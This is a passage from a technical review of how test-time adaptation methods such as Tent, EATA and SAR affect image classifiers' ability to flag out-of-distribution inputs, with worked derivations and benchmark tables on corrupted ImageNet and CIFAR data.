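v / (‖d‖/2)² = 4v / ‖d‖²

With v = 1 and ‖d‖ = 10, at most 4% of each group is on the wrong side. The inequality cannot show that the gap stays wide under corruption, so that part of the claim depends on experiments.

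The two accounts are largely compatible. A t-SNE map mostly preserves which points are neighbours. If fog scatters images widely along many directions while the classes differ along only one, the map can mix groups that a flat boundary would still separate. Overlapping distances to fixed class weights don't prove that the classes have mixed either. In the fog example, distance from a fixed point also failed even though the classes stayed 4 apart.

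Yang, Chen and Huang model an image's features as approximately s(x) + δ, where s(x) describes its class and δ is an offset that all images in the batch share. Subtracting a foggy car's features from a foggy deer's cancels δ and leaves the same difference as on a clear day. If the model were exact, fog would shift all the features by the same amount without mixing the classes.

Some of the mixing between known and unknown images may still be real, because the two groups looked at different features. Yang, Chen and Huang used the output of the last transformer block, whereas Lee, Yang and colleagues combined several layers. In Lee, Yang and colleagues' plots, Gaussian noise weakened the separation in deep layers, and defocus blur weakened it in early ones. Known and unknown images could therefore mix in the last layer but remain separable in an earlier one. Computing the labelled direction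 on the transformer features that mixed in the fog would help show whether the mixing is real.

Lee, Yang and colleagues call their direction an "oracle" because computing it requires the true labels, which no deployed detector has. The averages also include the images that the direction then separates, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new images. Each main test pairs ImageNet with one other dataset, so the direction may partly reflect differences in style between the two datasets.

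DART has to estimate the direction without labels. Its AUROC averaged 89.0% on corrupted ImageNet with RegNetY, but only 66.6% when the unknown images came from ImageNet-O. In another test, known-class images had the highest level of corruption and unknown ones a lower level. DART's AUROC fell below 0.4% because it separated the two groups almost perfectly but mistook the known one for the unknown. Lee, Yang and colleagues consider such unequal corruption unlikely when both kinds of object appear in the same surroundings.

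### Which inputs should a detector flag?

All these experiments treat a flag on a foggy car as a mistake. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the right decision depends on the classifier. The detector should accept an input if the classifier labels it correctly and flag it otherwise. It should therefore flag every input from an unknown class, since none of the available labels is correct, but flag a foggy car only if the classifier mislabels it.

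Averly and Chao present the model-specific definition as a way to settle the disagreement over domain shift. Under this definition, flagging every foggy car would be right if the classifier were perfect on clear days and always wrong in fog, while accepting them all would be right if the classifier never made a mistake on known classes. Real classifiers fall between these extremes. The transformer that Yang, Chen and Huang tested labelled 49.8% of corrupted ImageNet images correctly, so a detector should have flagged the other 50.2%.

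This makes some of the earlier results look less bad. A detector that gives a high OOD score to a misclassified image of a car in fog loses AUROC under the usual definition, although the warning might be useful to a driver. But a detector that ranks unknown images as more familiar than known ones is still failing, because accepting an unknown is a mistake under either definition.

The choice of definition also affects which detector looks best. Averly and Chao compared several scores across different classifiers and found that no score was best at all three tasks: catching unknown classes, errors on ordinary images and errors on domain-shifted images. The maximum softmax probability, the oldest of the scores, often beat newer ones at catching both kinds of error. Errors on domain-shifted images were easier to detect when the classifier was more robust.

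Under the model-specific definition, the set of inputs to flag changes whenever an update changes a known-class prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In Tent's test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a detector should have flagged the 40.8% that the source model got wrong, but only the 14.3% that the adapted model got wrong. At least 26.5% of the images moved from "flag" to "accept" even though the images didn't change. If the definition covers only unknown classes, a detector should flag none of these images before or after the update.

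Researchers who adopt the model-specific definition therefore have to recompute which inputs should be flagged after every update. A detector's AUROC can change even if all its scores stay the same, and two copies of a model that have adapted to different roads need different inputs flagged. A worse classifier can also make a detector look better. For example, a detector that flags every input is perfect if the classifier mislabels every input.

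The model-specific definition is more useful to an operator who mainly wants to avoid acting on wrong labels. The narrower definition suits an operator who needs to know that a new kind of object has appeared, because the remedy may be to add a class, whereas a mislabelled car requires a better classifier. The narrower definition also makes the effect of updates easier to measure. If the AUROC on the same test images changes after an update, the scores must have changed, because the correct answers are fixed.

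## How does updating the model on its own inputs make unknowns harder to flag?

Tent changes how a model processes an image by using the current batch's statistics for normalization and by updating the normalization scales and shifts to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. Either change can bring the scores of known and unknown inputs closer together.

### Unknowns in a batch shift the values of known inputs

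Suppose a channel has mean 0 for known inputs and mean 4 for unknown ones, with variance 1 in each group, and half the batch is unknown. The batch mean is 2 and the batch variance is 5. Of that variance, 1 comes from the spread within each group and 4 comes from each group's mean being 2 away from the batch mean. Normalisation subtracts 2 and divides by √5 (about 2.24), so known inputs average about −0.89 and unknown ones about +0.89.

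The groups are still separate. Each now has a standard deviation of 0.45, and their means are four standard deviations apart. But the later layers were trained on images for which this channel had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the scale is 1, the shift is 0, and the next operation is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The ReLU erased about half of the known inputs' values during training but now erases about 98% of them, along with anything the channel recorded about differences between known classes.

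The effect depends on the share of unknowns. The table shows it for a detector that flags values more than 1.96 from 0.

| Source of μ and σ | Known inputs land near | Unknown inputs land near | Known flagged | Unknown flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0 | 4 | 5.0% | 97.9% |
| Batch, 10% unknown | −0.26 | 2.30 | 0.4% | 70% |
| Batch, 50% unknown | −0.89 | 0.89 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Batch, 90% unknown | −2.30 | 0.26 | 70% | 0.4% |
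| Batch, all unknown | none present | 0 | none present | 5.0% |

When unknowns make up 50% of a batch, known and unknown inputs are equally far from 0, so distance from 0 ranks them no better than chance. After normalization, a batch of only deer has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same as the training images.

The same subtraction makes batch statistics useful in fog. If fog adds 3 to every value, subtracting the batch mean removes the 3. But the batch mean is a single number, so it doesn't show how much is due to fog and how much is due to deer.

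In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) nearly isolated the effect of this contamination by recomputing batch statistics, without gradient updates, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images mixed with unknowns. As the ratio of unknown to known images rose from 0.2 to 1, the area under the OSCR curve fell from 49.9% to 47.1%, while the source model's score stayed near 40%. Contamination therefore lowered the score by about three points, much less than the gain from correcting for the corruption.

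Li and Shelhamer found larger losses in known-class accuracy with SAR, a method that minimises entropy on inputs that pass a filter. Raising the unknown share from 25% to 75% cut accuracy from 29.6% to 18.4% in a network with batch normalisation. Accuracy fell less, from 35.3% to 28.7%, with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image. It stayed between 54% and 56% in a transformer with layer normalisation. Batch statistics may explain only part of the difference between networks, because SAR also updates the model and the transformer differs from the other two in much more than its normalisation. AUROC did not fall between the lowest and highest unknown share in any of the three networks, which suggests that adding unknowns harmed the classification of known classes more than the flagging of unknowns.

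Batch statistics can also be wrong when every image belongs to a known class. *DELTA* (2023) found that on CIFAR-100-C these statistics fluctuated widely and were inaccurate in most batches, because each batch is a small sample.

### Entropy minimisation raises confidence in any label

On all four benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used, batch statistics alone gave a higher AUROC than the source model, and adding entropy updates, as Tent does, gave a lower AUROC than batch statistics alone. The entropy updates are therefore more likely than the batch statistics to cause most of the harm.

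Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, derive how the entropy H = −Σ p_j log p_j responds to a change in one logit, z_k.

1. Raising z_k raises p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_j p_k.
2. By the chain rule, ∂H/∂z_k = −Σ (log p_j + 1) ∂p_j/∂z_k, summed over the classes j.
3. The "+1" terms cancel because the probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is ∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + H).

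A gradient descent step of size η adds η p_k(log p_k + H) to logit k. Here −log p_k measures how surprising class k would be, and H is the average surprise. A logit therefore rises if its class is less surprising than average and falls if it is more surprising.

Kang and Guo prove that the most probable class gets the largest increase, so its lead over every less probable class grows. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula, which does not include the true label, and notes that it acts on all the classes, not just the closest competitors.

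An unknown input with logits 1 and 0 has class probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and an entropy of 0.58. A gradient step of size 1 to reduce the entropy adds 0.73 × (−0.31 + 0.58), or about 0.20, to the first logit and subtracts the same amount from the second. The new logits, 1.20 and −0.20, raise the top class's probability to 0.80, although neither class is correct.

For the deer with logits 2, 1 and 1, one step of size 1 raises confidence from 57.6% to 66.2%. A second raises it to 75.6%, above the 70% threshold, so the deer is no longer flagged. The energy score also shifts toward that of a known input, but less, falling from −2.55 to −2.83 over the two steps. A threshold of −3.5 would still flag the deer.

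Uncertain inputs also produce larger updates than confident ones. With two classes, a step of size 1 moves each logit by p(1 − p) times the gap between the two logits. That is 0.20 for the unknown input above, but only 0.05 for a known input with 99% confidence.

These calculations change each image's logits directly. A real update changes scale and shift parameters that all images share, so the pulls from different images can reinforce or cancel one another. We can use the algebra to work out which way each image pulls, but only an experiment can show how the update changes the logits of a particular deer image.

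### Do feature vectors simply grow longer?

Zhao and colleagues propose a more specific account of how the model becomes more confident. Leaving out any constant term, the logit for class y is

z_y = ‖w_y‖ ‖a‖ cos θ_y

where a is the image's feature vector, w_y is the final layer's weight vector for the class, and θ_y is the angle between them. Tent leaves the final layer unchanged, so ‖w_y‖ is fixed. Larger logits have to come from longer feature vectors or from better alignment with the class weights. Zhao and colleagues argue that most of the gain comes from length, and that length grows for known and unknown inputs alike.

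Doubling the length of every feature vector doubles every logit. The labels stay the same, but the scores change.

| | Confidence before | Confidence after | Energy before | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 93.6% | 99.7% | −4.07 | −8.00 |
| Deer | 57.6% | 78.7% | −2.55 | −4.24 |

The deer now passes both the 70% confidence threshold and the energy threshold of −3.5. But both scores still rank the car as more familiar, and the gap in energy has widened. Equal growth in feature length can make a fixed threshold useless without lowering AUROC, as the uniform stretch did in the Gaussian example. Longer features could explain a lower AUROC only if the features of unknown inputs grew more than those of known inputs, or if something else also changed.

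Zhao and colleagues tested their account by adapting a small convolutional network to CIFAR-10-C mixed with corrupted images of house numbers, minimising entropy on the images that the method classified as known. Feature length rose steadily through the sequence of corruptions, whereas it stayed stable without adaptation.

The experiment shows that features grow longer during entropy minimisation. Zhao and colleagues do not report how much the angles changed, so the experiment does not show that length accounts for most of the added confidence. It also does not show that the growth caused the loss in detection.

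Detectors that use the length of feature vectors expect known inputs to have longer vectors than unknown inputs, but Zhao and colleagues found the opposite early in adaptation. They do not explain this result, which complicates the account above.

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports related growth in a different network. As Tent adapted the network to ImageNet images with artificial snow, the logit vectors rapidly grew longer, and the logits of different images became more alike. This agrees with the length account, but better alignment with the class weights could also produce larger logits.

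Vision-language models such as CLIP scale every feature vector to length 1 before computing class scores, so longer features cannot make them more confident. Kang and Guo still found that, on some corruptions, Tent caused six of seven such models to assign most images to a single class, using streams that contained only known classes. Changes in the direction of the features are therefore enough to cause severe overconfidence, at least in this kind of model.

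### An accepted unknown influences the next decision

A missed unknown is a single mistake when the model's weights are fixed, but it can lead to more mistakes when the model adapts. For example, a system that learns only from inputs its detector accepts would also learn from the unknowns the detector missed.

1. A horse appears. The model labels it a cyclist with 90% confidence, and the detector accepts it.
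2. The update lowers the entropy of that prediction by adjusting the scales and shifts, so that the features behind "cyclist" count for more.
3. A deer with some of the same features arrives. The old weights would have given it 69% confidence, but the new ones give it 71%.
4. The detector accepts the deer too, and it contributes to the next update.

Tent has no filter, so even a deer flagged as unknown contributes to the update. A filter keeps flagged inputs out of the update but lets through the unknowns that the model most confidently mistakes for known classes.

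Li and Shelhamer looked for this reinforcement in a stream with two batches of unknown images between successive batches of known ones. During the first pass over the unknowns, the loss changed by an average of −0.0182 on unknown inputs (standard deviation 0.1709) and −0.0035 on known inputs (standard deviation 0.2602). They take this as a sign that adaptation may reinforce overconfidence on unknowns.

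The direction of the change fits the feedback account, but the evidence is weak. The average change for unknowns is about a tenth of its standard deviation, so the loss must often have risen. An average that small would need roughly 350 independent measurements to lie two standard errors from zero. Li and Shelhamer also do not say which adaptation method produced these figures.

They conclude that existing methods are highly sensitive to unknowns mixed into the same batches as known inputs, but largely insensitive to unknowns in separate batches. However, separate batches did not help Tent flag unknowns. Its AUROC was 38.5% when known and unknown batches alternated, compared with 42.7% when every batch was half unknown. One reason may be that normalisation centres a batch of only unknowns where known inputs used to be, as the last row of the batch-statistics table suggests.

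### Forgetting and collapse over long streams

Wang, Fink and colleagues designed CoTTA for their continual setting to address error accumulation and forgetting. Error accumulation occurs when a model learns from its own wrong labels and then produces more of them. Forgetting occurs when updates overwrite what the model learned in training. CoTTA learns from predictions averaged over several altered copies of each image and restores randomly chosen weights to the values they had before adaptation, as *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes.

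Press and colleagues later built much longer streams, in which one corruption gradually fades into another. Their method, RDumb, resets all the weights to their source-model values at a fixed interval, such as every 1,000 steps. This erases accumulated errors, but Lim and colleagues show that it also erases useful adaptation, so accuracy drops sharply after each reset.

Forgetting can go unnoticed because most studies measure accuracy only on the current domain, as *AcTTA* (2026) points out. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) checks for it by testing the model on validation images from the first domain after each of 15 domain shifts. Forgetting could also cause false alarms in a detector. If adapting to hours of fog overwrites what the model learned about cars in clear weather, the detector may flag those cars as unknown when the fog lifts.

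In the extreme case, the model collapses, assigning nearly every input to one or a few classes. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace this to a skew that exists before adaptation begins. A domain shift moves some classes across a fixed decision boundary, so the model assigns images from several classes to one. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged group, which pulls in more images and increases the skew.

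They compared the share of images that the model assigned to one class before and after adaptation.

| Test | Class | True share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| ImageNet, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |

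The severe skews grew into collapse, but adaptation almost removed a milder one at hospital 4. Entropy minimisation therefore does not always amplify a skew, though four cases are too few to establish how severe a skew must be before it does.

Kang and Guo prove that if every image in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least *e* raised to the power of minus the average entropy. At an average entropy of 0.1, that is at least 90%. Once the predictions agree, the closer the method gets to its goal of zero entropy, the more completely the model collapses onto that class. Confidence then does little to help a detector separate unknown inputs from known ones, because a car and a deer both get the same label with almost full confidence.

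Collapse is not inevitable. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran 256 batches of corrupted CIFAR-10 images without resetting the model. They found no collapse with batch statistics alone, with Tent, or with a version of EATA, which learns only from confident and varied inputs. But the stream was short compared with RDumb's 1,000-step reset interval, and the task had only ten classes. Collapse also occurs in text classification, where *CTTA-T* (2025) reports it in every method it compared with its own on long sequences of difficult tasks.

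### Which mechanisms need unknowns in the stream?

Unknowns can contaminate batch statistics only when they share a batch with known inputs, and the feedback loop requires at least one unknown to influence an update. The other mechanisms can operate without any unknowns. Chen and colleagues, Nielen and colleagues, and Kang and Guo all observed overconfidence or collapse on streams of known classes. A model that has adapted to cars in fog for an hour could therefore already be overconfident when it first receives an image of an unknown class, such as a deer.

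Unknowns can still make an otherwise successful adaptation fail. In *Back to Source*, Yang and colleagues ran Tent on a transformer through the ImageNet-C corruptions. Known-class accuracy was 58.1% without unknowns, but averaged 22.4% when unknowns made up half the stream. It depended heavily on the kind of unknown, at 3.8% with textures and 55.3% with SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet. The transformer uses layer normalisation, which doesn't depend on batch statistics, so the unknowns must have reduced accuracy through the updates.

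On LAION-C, Tent failed even without unknowns, cutting known-class accuracy from the source model's 16.2% to 0.84%.

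## Does adaptation help or hurt the flagging of unknown inputs in experiments?

Adaptation can help or hurt the flagging of unknown inputs. In most tests, Tent made unknowns harder to flag, while recomputing batch statistics alone made them easier. Several other methods helped when unknowns were rare and hurt when they were common. None of these methods has a step for rejecting unknowns. EATA and SAR filter their inputs, but only to keep updates on known classes reliable.

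### A continual test on ImageNet-C

Yang and colleagues tested a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, without resetting the model between corruptions. Half the images in the stream were unknown and came from one of six datasets: Places365 and SUN (scenes), Textures, iNaturalist (plants and animals), and SSB-Hard and NINCO (objects outside ImageNet's classes). Each method made one update per batch of 64 images. They tuned each method's settings on only the first combination of dataset and corruption, because an operator could not tune for future conditions. They computed AUROC from the energy score.

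The table gives averages over the six unknown datasets, with accuracy on a stream of known classes for comparison.

| Method | What it updates | Accuracy without unknowns | Accuracy, half unknown | AUROC, half unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Nothing | 49.8% | 49.8% | 68.0% |
| Tent | Scales and shifts | 58.1% | 22.4% | 50.9% |
| CoTTA | All weights | 50.1% | 49.5% | 64.5% |
| EATA | Scales and shifts | 59.9% | 52.9% | 67.3% |
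| SAR | Scales and shifts | – | 50.4% | 61.5% |
| ViDA | Added adapter modules | 56.5% | 53.0% | 47.9% |
| DPCore | Prompts | 61.7% | 54.1% | 76.2% |

Tent lowered both accuracy and AUROC. ViDA, which adds small modules to the network and trains those, had a more misleading result. Its accuracy on known classes was higher than the source model's, but its AUROC fell by 20 points to slightly below chance. When the unknowns were SUN scenes, its AUROC was 30.4%.

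Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence of good detection. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) reports a similar pattern on smaller images. RoTTA, a method for stable adaptation to known classes, generally had high accuracy but a lower AUROC than UniEnt, which is designed for data streams that include unknown inputs.

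DPCore raised detection AUROC by eight points, which shows that adaptation does not have to damage detection. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns prompts, which are extra inputs to the transformer, for the domains it encounters. It has no step for rejecting unknown inputs.

The choice of the energy score does not explain these results. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with entropy, the largest logit and the maximum softmax probability. ViDA's H-score stayed between 47.9% and 48.4%, compared with 56.4% to 57.3% for the source model. The detector's score doesn't affect ViDA's accuracy, so its AUROC must have stayed low too.

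The kind of unknown mattered more. The next table breaks down the AUROC by dataset.

| Method | Places365 | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | SSB-Hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 66.8% | 70.5% | 78.7% | 71.4% | 56.3% | 64.5% |
| Tent | 49.3% | 44.6% | 50.1% | 38.9% | 62.5% | 59.8% |
| EATA | 65.4% | 72.1% | 72.9% | 70.8% | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| SAR | 59.6% | 60.0% | 64.3% | 57.9% | 60.5% | 66.8% |
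| ViDA | 59.8% | 36.8% | 35.9% | 30.4% | 61.9% | 62.9% |

All four adaptation methods beat the source model on SSB-Hard, the dataset where the source model did worst. Tent and ViDA fell furthest below the source model on iNaturalist, SUN and Textures, where the source model did best.

### How common are the unknowns?

A stream in which half the inputs are unknown is extreme for most deployments. Yang and colleagues also tested smaller shares of unknown inputs, and the ranking of the methods changed. The table gives the average AUROC over the six datasets.

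| Unknown share | Source model | Tent | CoTTA | EATA | SAR | ViDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.9% | 65.3% | 67.5% | 70.6% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| 20% | 68.1% | 60.3% | 67.0% | 70.1% | 69.2% | 63.5% |
| 30% | 68.2% | 54.4% | 66.6% | 69.4% | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| 40% | 68.1% | 53.8% | 65.8% | 67.8% | 64.5% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 68.0% | 50.9% | 64.5% | 67.3% | 61.5% | 47.9% |

With 10% unknowns, EATA, SAR and ViDA all had a higher AUROC than the source model and were six to nine points more accurate. ViDA's AUROC fell below the source model's at 20%, SAR's at 30% and EATA's at 40%. An operator who expects few unknowns could reasonably choose any of the three, but would lose the AUROC advantage if unknowns became common.

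Tent's averages combine runs that went well with runs that collapsed. At a 10% share, its accuracy was between 57% and 59% on five of the datasets but 17.2% on Places365. At 20%, it was 56.9% on Places365 but fell to 31.2% on Textures and 33.8% on iNaturalist. On SSB-Hard, it was above 58% at 20% and 40% but 17.7% at 30%. These jumps suggest that whether Tent collapses depends partly on chance, for example on which images are in the same batch.

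EATA can still improve detection when half the inputs in the stream are unknown. On LAION-C, the benchmark with harsher distortions, it raised accuracy from 16.2% to 23.1% and AUROC from 55.2% to 57.5%. At a milder severity, it raised accuracy from 51.4% to 61.3% and AUROC from 68.4% to 70.0%. Tent's accuracy fell to 2.2% even at the milder severity.

Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Alignment*, found a larger gain for EATA with the same type of transformer and the same six unknown datasets. Every batch in their stream contained equal parts of noise, motion blur, fog and altered contrast, so the model never had a single domain to adapt to. EATA raised accuracy from 38.5% to 53.5% and AUROC from 57.2% to 64.8%. This result is not typical, because Bian and colleagues highlight EATA as the most accurate of the earlier methods they tested, apart from the one they built on.

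### House numbers and similar photographs

Li and Shelhamer built a benchmark at two scales to measure known-class accuracy and detection together. At the small scale, they mixed CIFAR-10-C with an equal number of images from SVHN-C or CIFAR-100-C, used batches of 200, and reset the model after each corruption. At the large scale, they mixed ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O-C or Textures-C, used batches of 64, and did not reset the model.

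The small-scale results show how much the type of unknown matters.

| Method | Accuracy with SVHN-C | AUROC with SVHN-C | Accuracy with CIFAR-100-C | AUROC with CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7% | 77.9% | 81.7% | 77.6% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 87.2% | 77.0% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 86.8% | 80.3% |
| Source model with sigmoid | 81.5% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 78.4% |
| Tent with sigmoid | 85.1% | 83.0% | 86.1% | 81.4% |

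With house numbers as the unknowns, Tent gained 3.5 points of accuracy and lost 7.9 points of AUROC. With CIFAR-100-C, it gained 5.5 points of accuracy and lost only 0.6 points of AUROC. Li and Shelhamer suggest that CIFAR-100-C images resemble the known classes so closely that updating on them helps with known images, or at least doesn't interfere. The area under the OSCR curve, which combines both tasks, fell from 68.4% to 63.7% with house numbers but rose from 68.3% to 70.6% with CIFAR-100-C.

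Tent's 85.3% accuracy also assumes that the system accepts every known-class image. Li and Shelhamer looked for the entropy threshold that best balanced the two tasks. At that threshold, the system accepted and correctly labelled 70.2% of the known-class images and flagged 59.8% of the house numbers.

The last two rows of the table use sigmoid outputs instead of softmax. A sigmoid gives each class a separate probability, so all of them can be low for a deer. Li and Shelhamer retrained the final layer for sigmoid outputs on the original training data, then minimised the entropy of those outputs. With this change, Tent raised AUROC instead of lowering it, so entropy minimisation does not always harm detection.

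### Freezing the model is not a safe default

The large-scale test went badly for the source model too. On ImageNet-C mixed with ImageNet-O-C, Li and Shelhamer found that the unadapted ResNet-50 labelled 18.2% of known-class images correctly and had an AUROC of 43.5%, which is below chance. A threshold that accepted 95% of the known-class images also accepted 95.8% of the unknown ones, so freezing this model would not have preserved a useful detector.

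Adaptation did not fix the flagging of unknown inputs. Tent reduced accuracy to 5.6% and left AUROC at 42.7%. SAR raised accuracy to 26.3%, but its AUROC was 41.0%. Tent with sigmoid outputs also did poorly at this scale, with 7.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 45.2%.

Unknown inputs explain only part of Tent's failure here. Without them, its accuracy was 9.6%, about half the source model's. Adding ImageNet-O-C to the stream reduced accuracy to 5.6%, and adding Textures-C reduced it to 2.5%.

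### Mixed batches and bursts

Unknowns may arrive in bursts, as when a vehicle passes a herd of deer. Li and Shelhamer simulated this by placing one, two or three batches of unknown images between successive batches of known ones. This also changes the share of unknowns, to 50%, 67% and 75% respectively. Comparing bursts with mixed batches at the same share separates the effect of bursts from the effect of the share.

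| Method | Mixed batches, 50% unknown | Bursts, 50% unknown | Mixed batches, 75% unknown | Bursts, 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 42.7% | 38.5% | 39.2% | 34.5% |
| SAR, batch normalisation | 41.0% | 40.4% | 43.8% | 36.7% |
| SAR, group normalisation | 51.7% | 47.6% | 52.9% | 47.6% |

In every row, AUROC was lower with bursts than with mixed batches. Li and Shelhamer conclude that methods are largely insensitive to separate batches of unknowns. This best fits SAR with group normalisation, which had an AUROC of 47.6% and an accuracy of 31.4% at every burst length. With group normalisation, a batch of unknowns can affect later predictions only through an update, and SAR's filter may have blocked most of those updates.

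### Does the normalisation layer matter?

SAR's AUROC on ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O-C was 41% to 44% in a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, 51% to 53% in one with group normalisation, and 69% to 71% in a transformer with layer normalisation. Li and Shelhamer do not give an AUROC before adaptation for the group-normalised network or the transformer, so the normalisation layers may not be the cause of these differences. The transformer may have been the better detector from the start.

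The paper is also inconsistent about which normalisation is most stable when the share of unknowns changes. It is layer normalisation in the analysis but group normalisation in the conclusion. The figures support either answer, depending on the measure. Between shares of 25% and 75%, accuracy varied by 1.9 points with layer normalisation and 6.6 with group normalisation, whereas AUROC varied by 2.4 points with layer normalisation and 1.6 with group normalisation.

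Gao and colleagues provide the missing comparison on the same pair of datasets for DeiT-Base, another transformer with layer normalisation. Its AUROC was 56.0% before adaptation, 59.5% with Tent, 58.0% with EATA and 53.5% with CoTTA. All three methods raised accuracy by four to nine points. Tent can therefore improve both accuracy and detection in a transformer, even when half the inputs are unknown.

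### Batch statistics and CoTTA can improve detection

Zhao and colleagues found more cases in which adaptation helped. The table gives the AUROC for their four mixtures, which had equal numbers of known and unknown images. Tiny-ImageNet-C is a corrupted set of smaller ImageNet-style images.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C | CIFAR-100-C with SVHN-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O-C | ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O-C |
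|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 77.9% | 60.6% | 53.8% | 49.6% |
| Batch statistics only | 80.4% | 72.5% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| CoTTA | 85.9% | 77.0% | 41.4% | 55.6% |
| Tent | 65.4% | 65.0% | 49.8% | 51.3% |
| EATA | 84.3% | 88.6% | 57.6% | 53.1% |

Batch statistics and EATA improved AUROC on all four mixtures, CoTTA on three and Tent on two. EATA's 28-point gain on CIFAR-100-C is the largest in the table. Batch statistics also raised accuracy on all four, by 2 to 15 points.

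These gains are limited because batch statistics need large batches. On CIFAR-100-C, Gao and colleagues found that the area under the OSCR curve was 47.1% with batches of 200 but 38.6% with batches of 8, slightly below the source model's 39.9%. A system that classifies a few images at a time might therefore gain nothing.

CoTTA's improvement did not last when Gao and colleagues ran the methods through the CIFAR-10-C stream ten times without a reset. Its AUROC fell from 85.9% after one pass to 47.3% after ten, and its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 35.9%. EATA's AUROC fell from 84.3% to 64.5%. AUROC stayed at 80.4% with batch statistics alone, because that method recomputes its statistics for each batch and so doesn't accumulate errors.

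### Recognising actions by people, animals and cartoons

Zhao and colleagues also tested models that recognise seven actions, such as walking and jumping, from video and sound. The models learned from one kind of performer and then adapted to another. The unknown clips came from EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of recordings of people in their kitchens. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trained on | Adapted to | Source model | Tent | SAR |
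|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Animals | 45.9% | 65.6% | 68.4% |
| Humans | Cartoons | 22.5% | 47.3% | 48.7% |
| Cartoons | Animals | 70.8% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Cartoons | Humans | 67.7% | 65.2% | 66.9% |

Tent raised AUROC by 20 and 25 points for the models trained on humans but lowered it for those trained on cartoons. A likely reason is that the kitchen clips also show humans. To a model trained on humans, an unknown activity in a kitchen may look more familiar than a known action by a cartoon character. Adapting to the new performers would reduce that mismatch. The models trained on cartoons did not have this problem before adapting, so they had less to gain.

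Adaptation helped most where the source model's detector was poor, as it did across the six unknown datasets in the ImageNet-C test. This is only a tendency, because Tent did not help in Li and Shelhamer's large-scale test even though the source model was below chance.

### Why do Tent's results differ on the same data?

On CIFAR-10-C mixed with SVHN-C, Tent reached 85.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 70.0% in Li and Shelhamer's test, but 79.4% and 65.4% in Zhao and colleagues'. A difference in networks almost certainly doesn't explain the gap. The two papers give different depths, 28 and 40 layers, but their source models' results agree to within 0.01 points on accuracy, AUROC, FPR95 and the area under the OSCR curve, which would be very unlikely with two different networks. Both tests also used batches of 200 with equal numbers of known and unknown images.

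Li and Shelhamer reset the model after each corruption, while Zhao and colleagues followed the protocol of Gao and colleagues, which never resets it. Tent's accuracy differed between the two tests by 2.1 points without unknowns (87.9% against 85.9%) and by 5.9 points with them. The larger gap is what one would expect if harm from the unknowns carries over from one corruption to the next. But resets alone don't prevent the harm, because Tent's AUROC fell well below the source model's even with resets.

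The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could also contribute. Zhao and colleagues used 0.001 for Tent, but Li and Shelhamer do not state theirs. Gao and colleagues varied the learning rate on CIFAR-100-C. On that dataset, the area under the OSCR curve was 39.9% for the source model and 47.1% with batch statistics alone.

| Tent's learning rate | Area under the OSCR curve |
|---|---|
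| 0.005 | 10.6% |
| 0.001 | 42.2% |
| 0.0005 | 42.4% |
| 0.0001 | 48.4% |

Tent was far worse than the source model, slightly better than it, or better than batch statistics alone, depending on this one setting. Smaller batches were similarly harmful. At a learning rate of 0.001, the result fell from 42.2% with batches of 200 to 8.1% with batches of 32.

The choice of OOD score can also change whether adaptation helps or hurts. On the same data, Tent beat the source model by 2.4 points with the energy score but trailed it by 2.8 points with the maximum softmax probability.

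On ImageNet-C with ImageNet-O-C, the starting network is a more likely explanation. Neither group reset its model, and both used a ResNet-50 with batches of 64. But Gao and colleagues started from one trained with AugMix, which alters training images to make a network more robust. Tent raised that network's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.8%, but lowered that of Li and Shelhamer's standard network from 18.2% to 5.6%. The gap was nearly as large without the unknown inputs (45.9% versus 9.6%), so it must come from the network or the update settings. No experiment varied those two separately.

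### Artificial corruptions and fixed mixtures

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which a program adds the same full-strength corruption to known and unknown images. The action videos are one exception, and Li and Shelhamer's test on ImageNet-R is another. ImageNet-R shows 200 of ImageNet's classes as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions, and the unknowns came from ImageNet-O. The AUROC was 51.4% with Tent, 50.8% with EATA and 46.0% with SAR. It was only 26.3% for SAR with group normalisation, which had done better than the batch-normalised version on corrupted images. Detection was therefore poor after adaptation, but Li and Shelhamer do not report the source model's AUROC on this pair, so it is unclear whether adaptation made detection worse.

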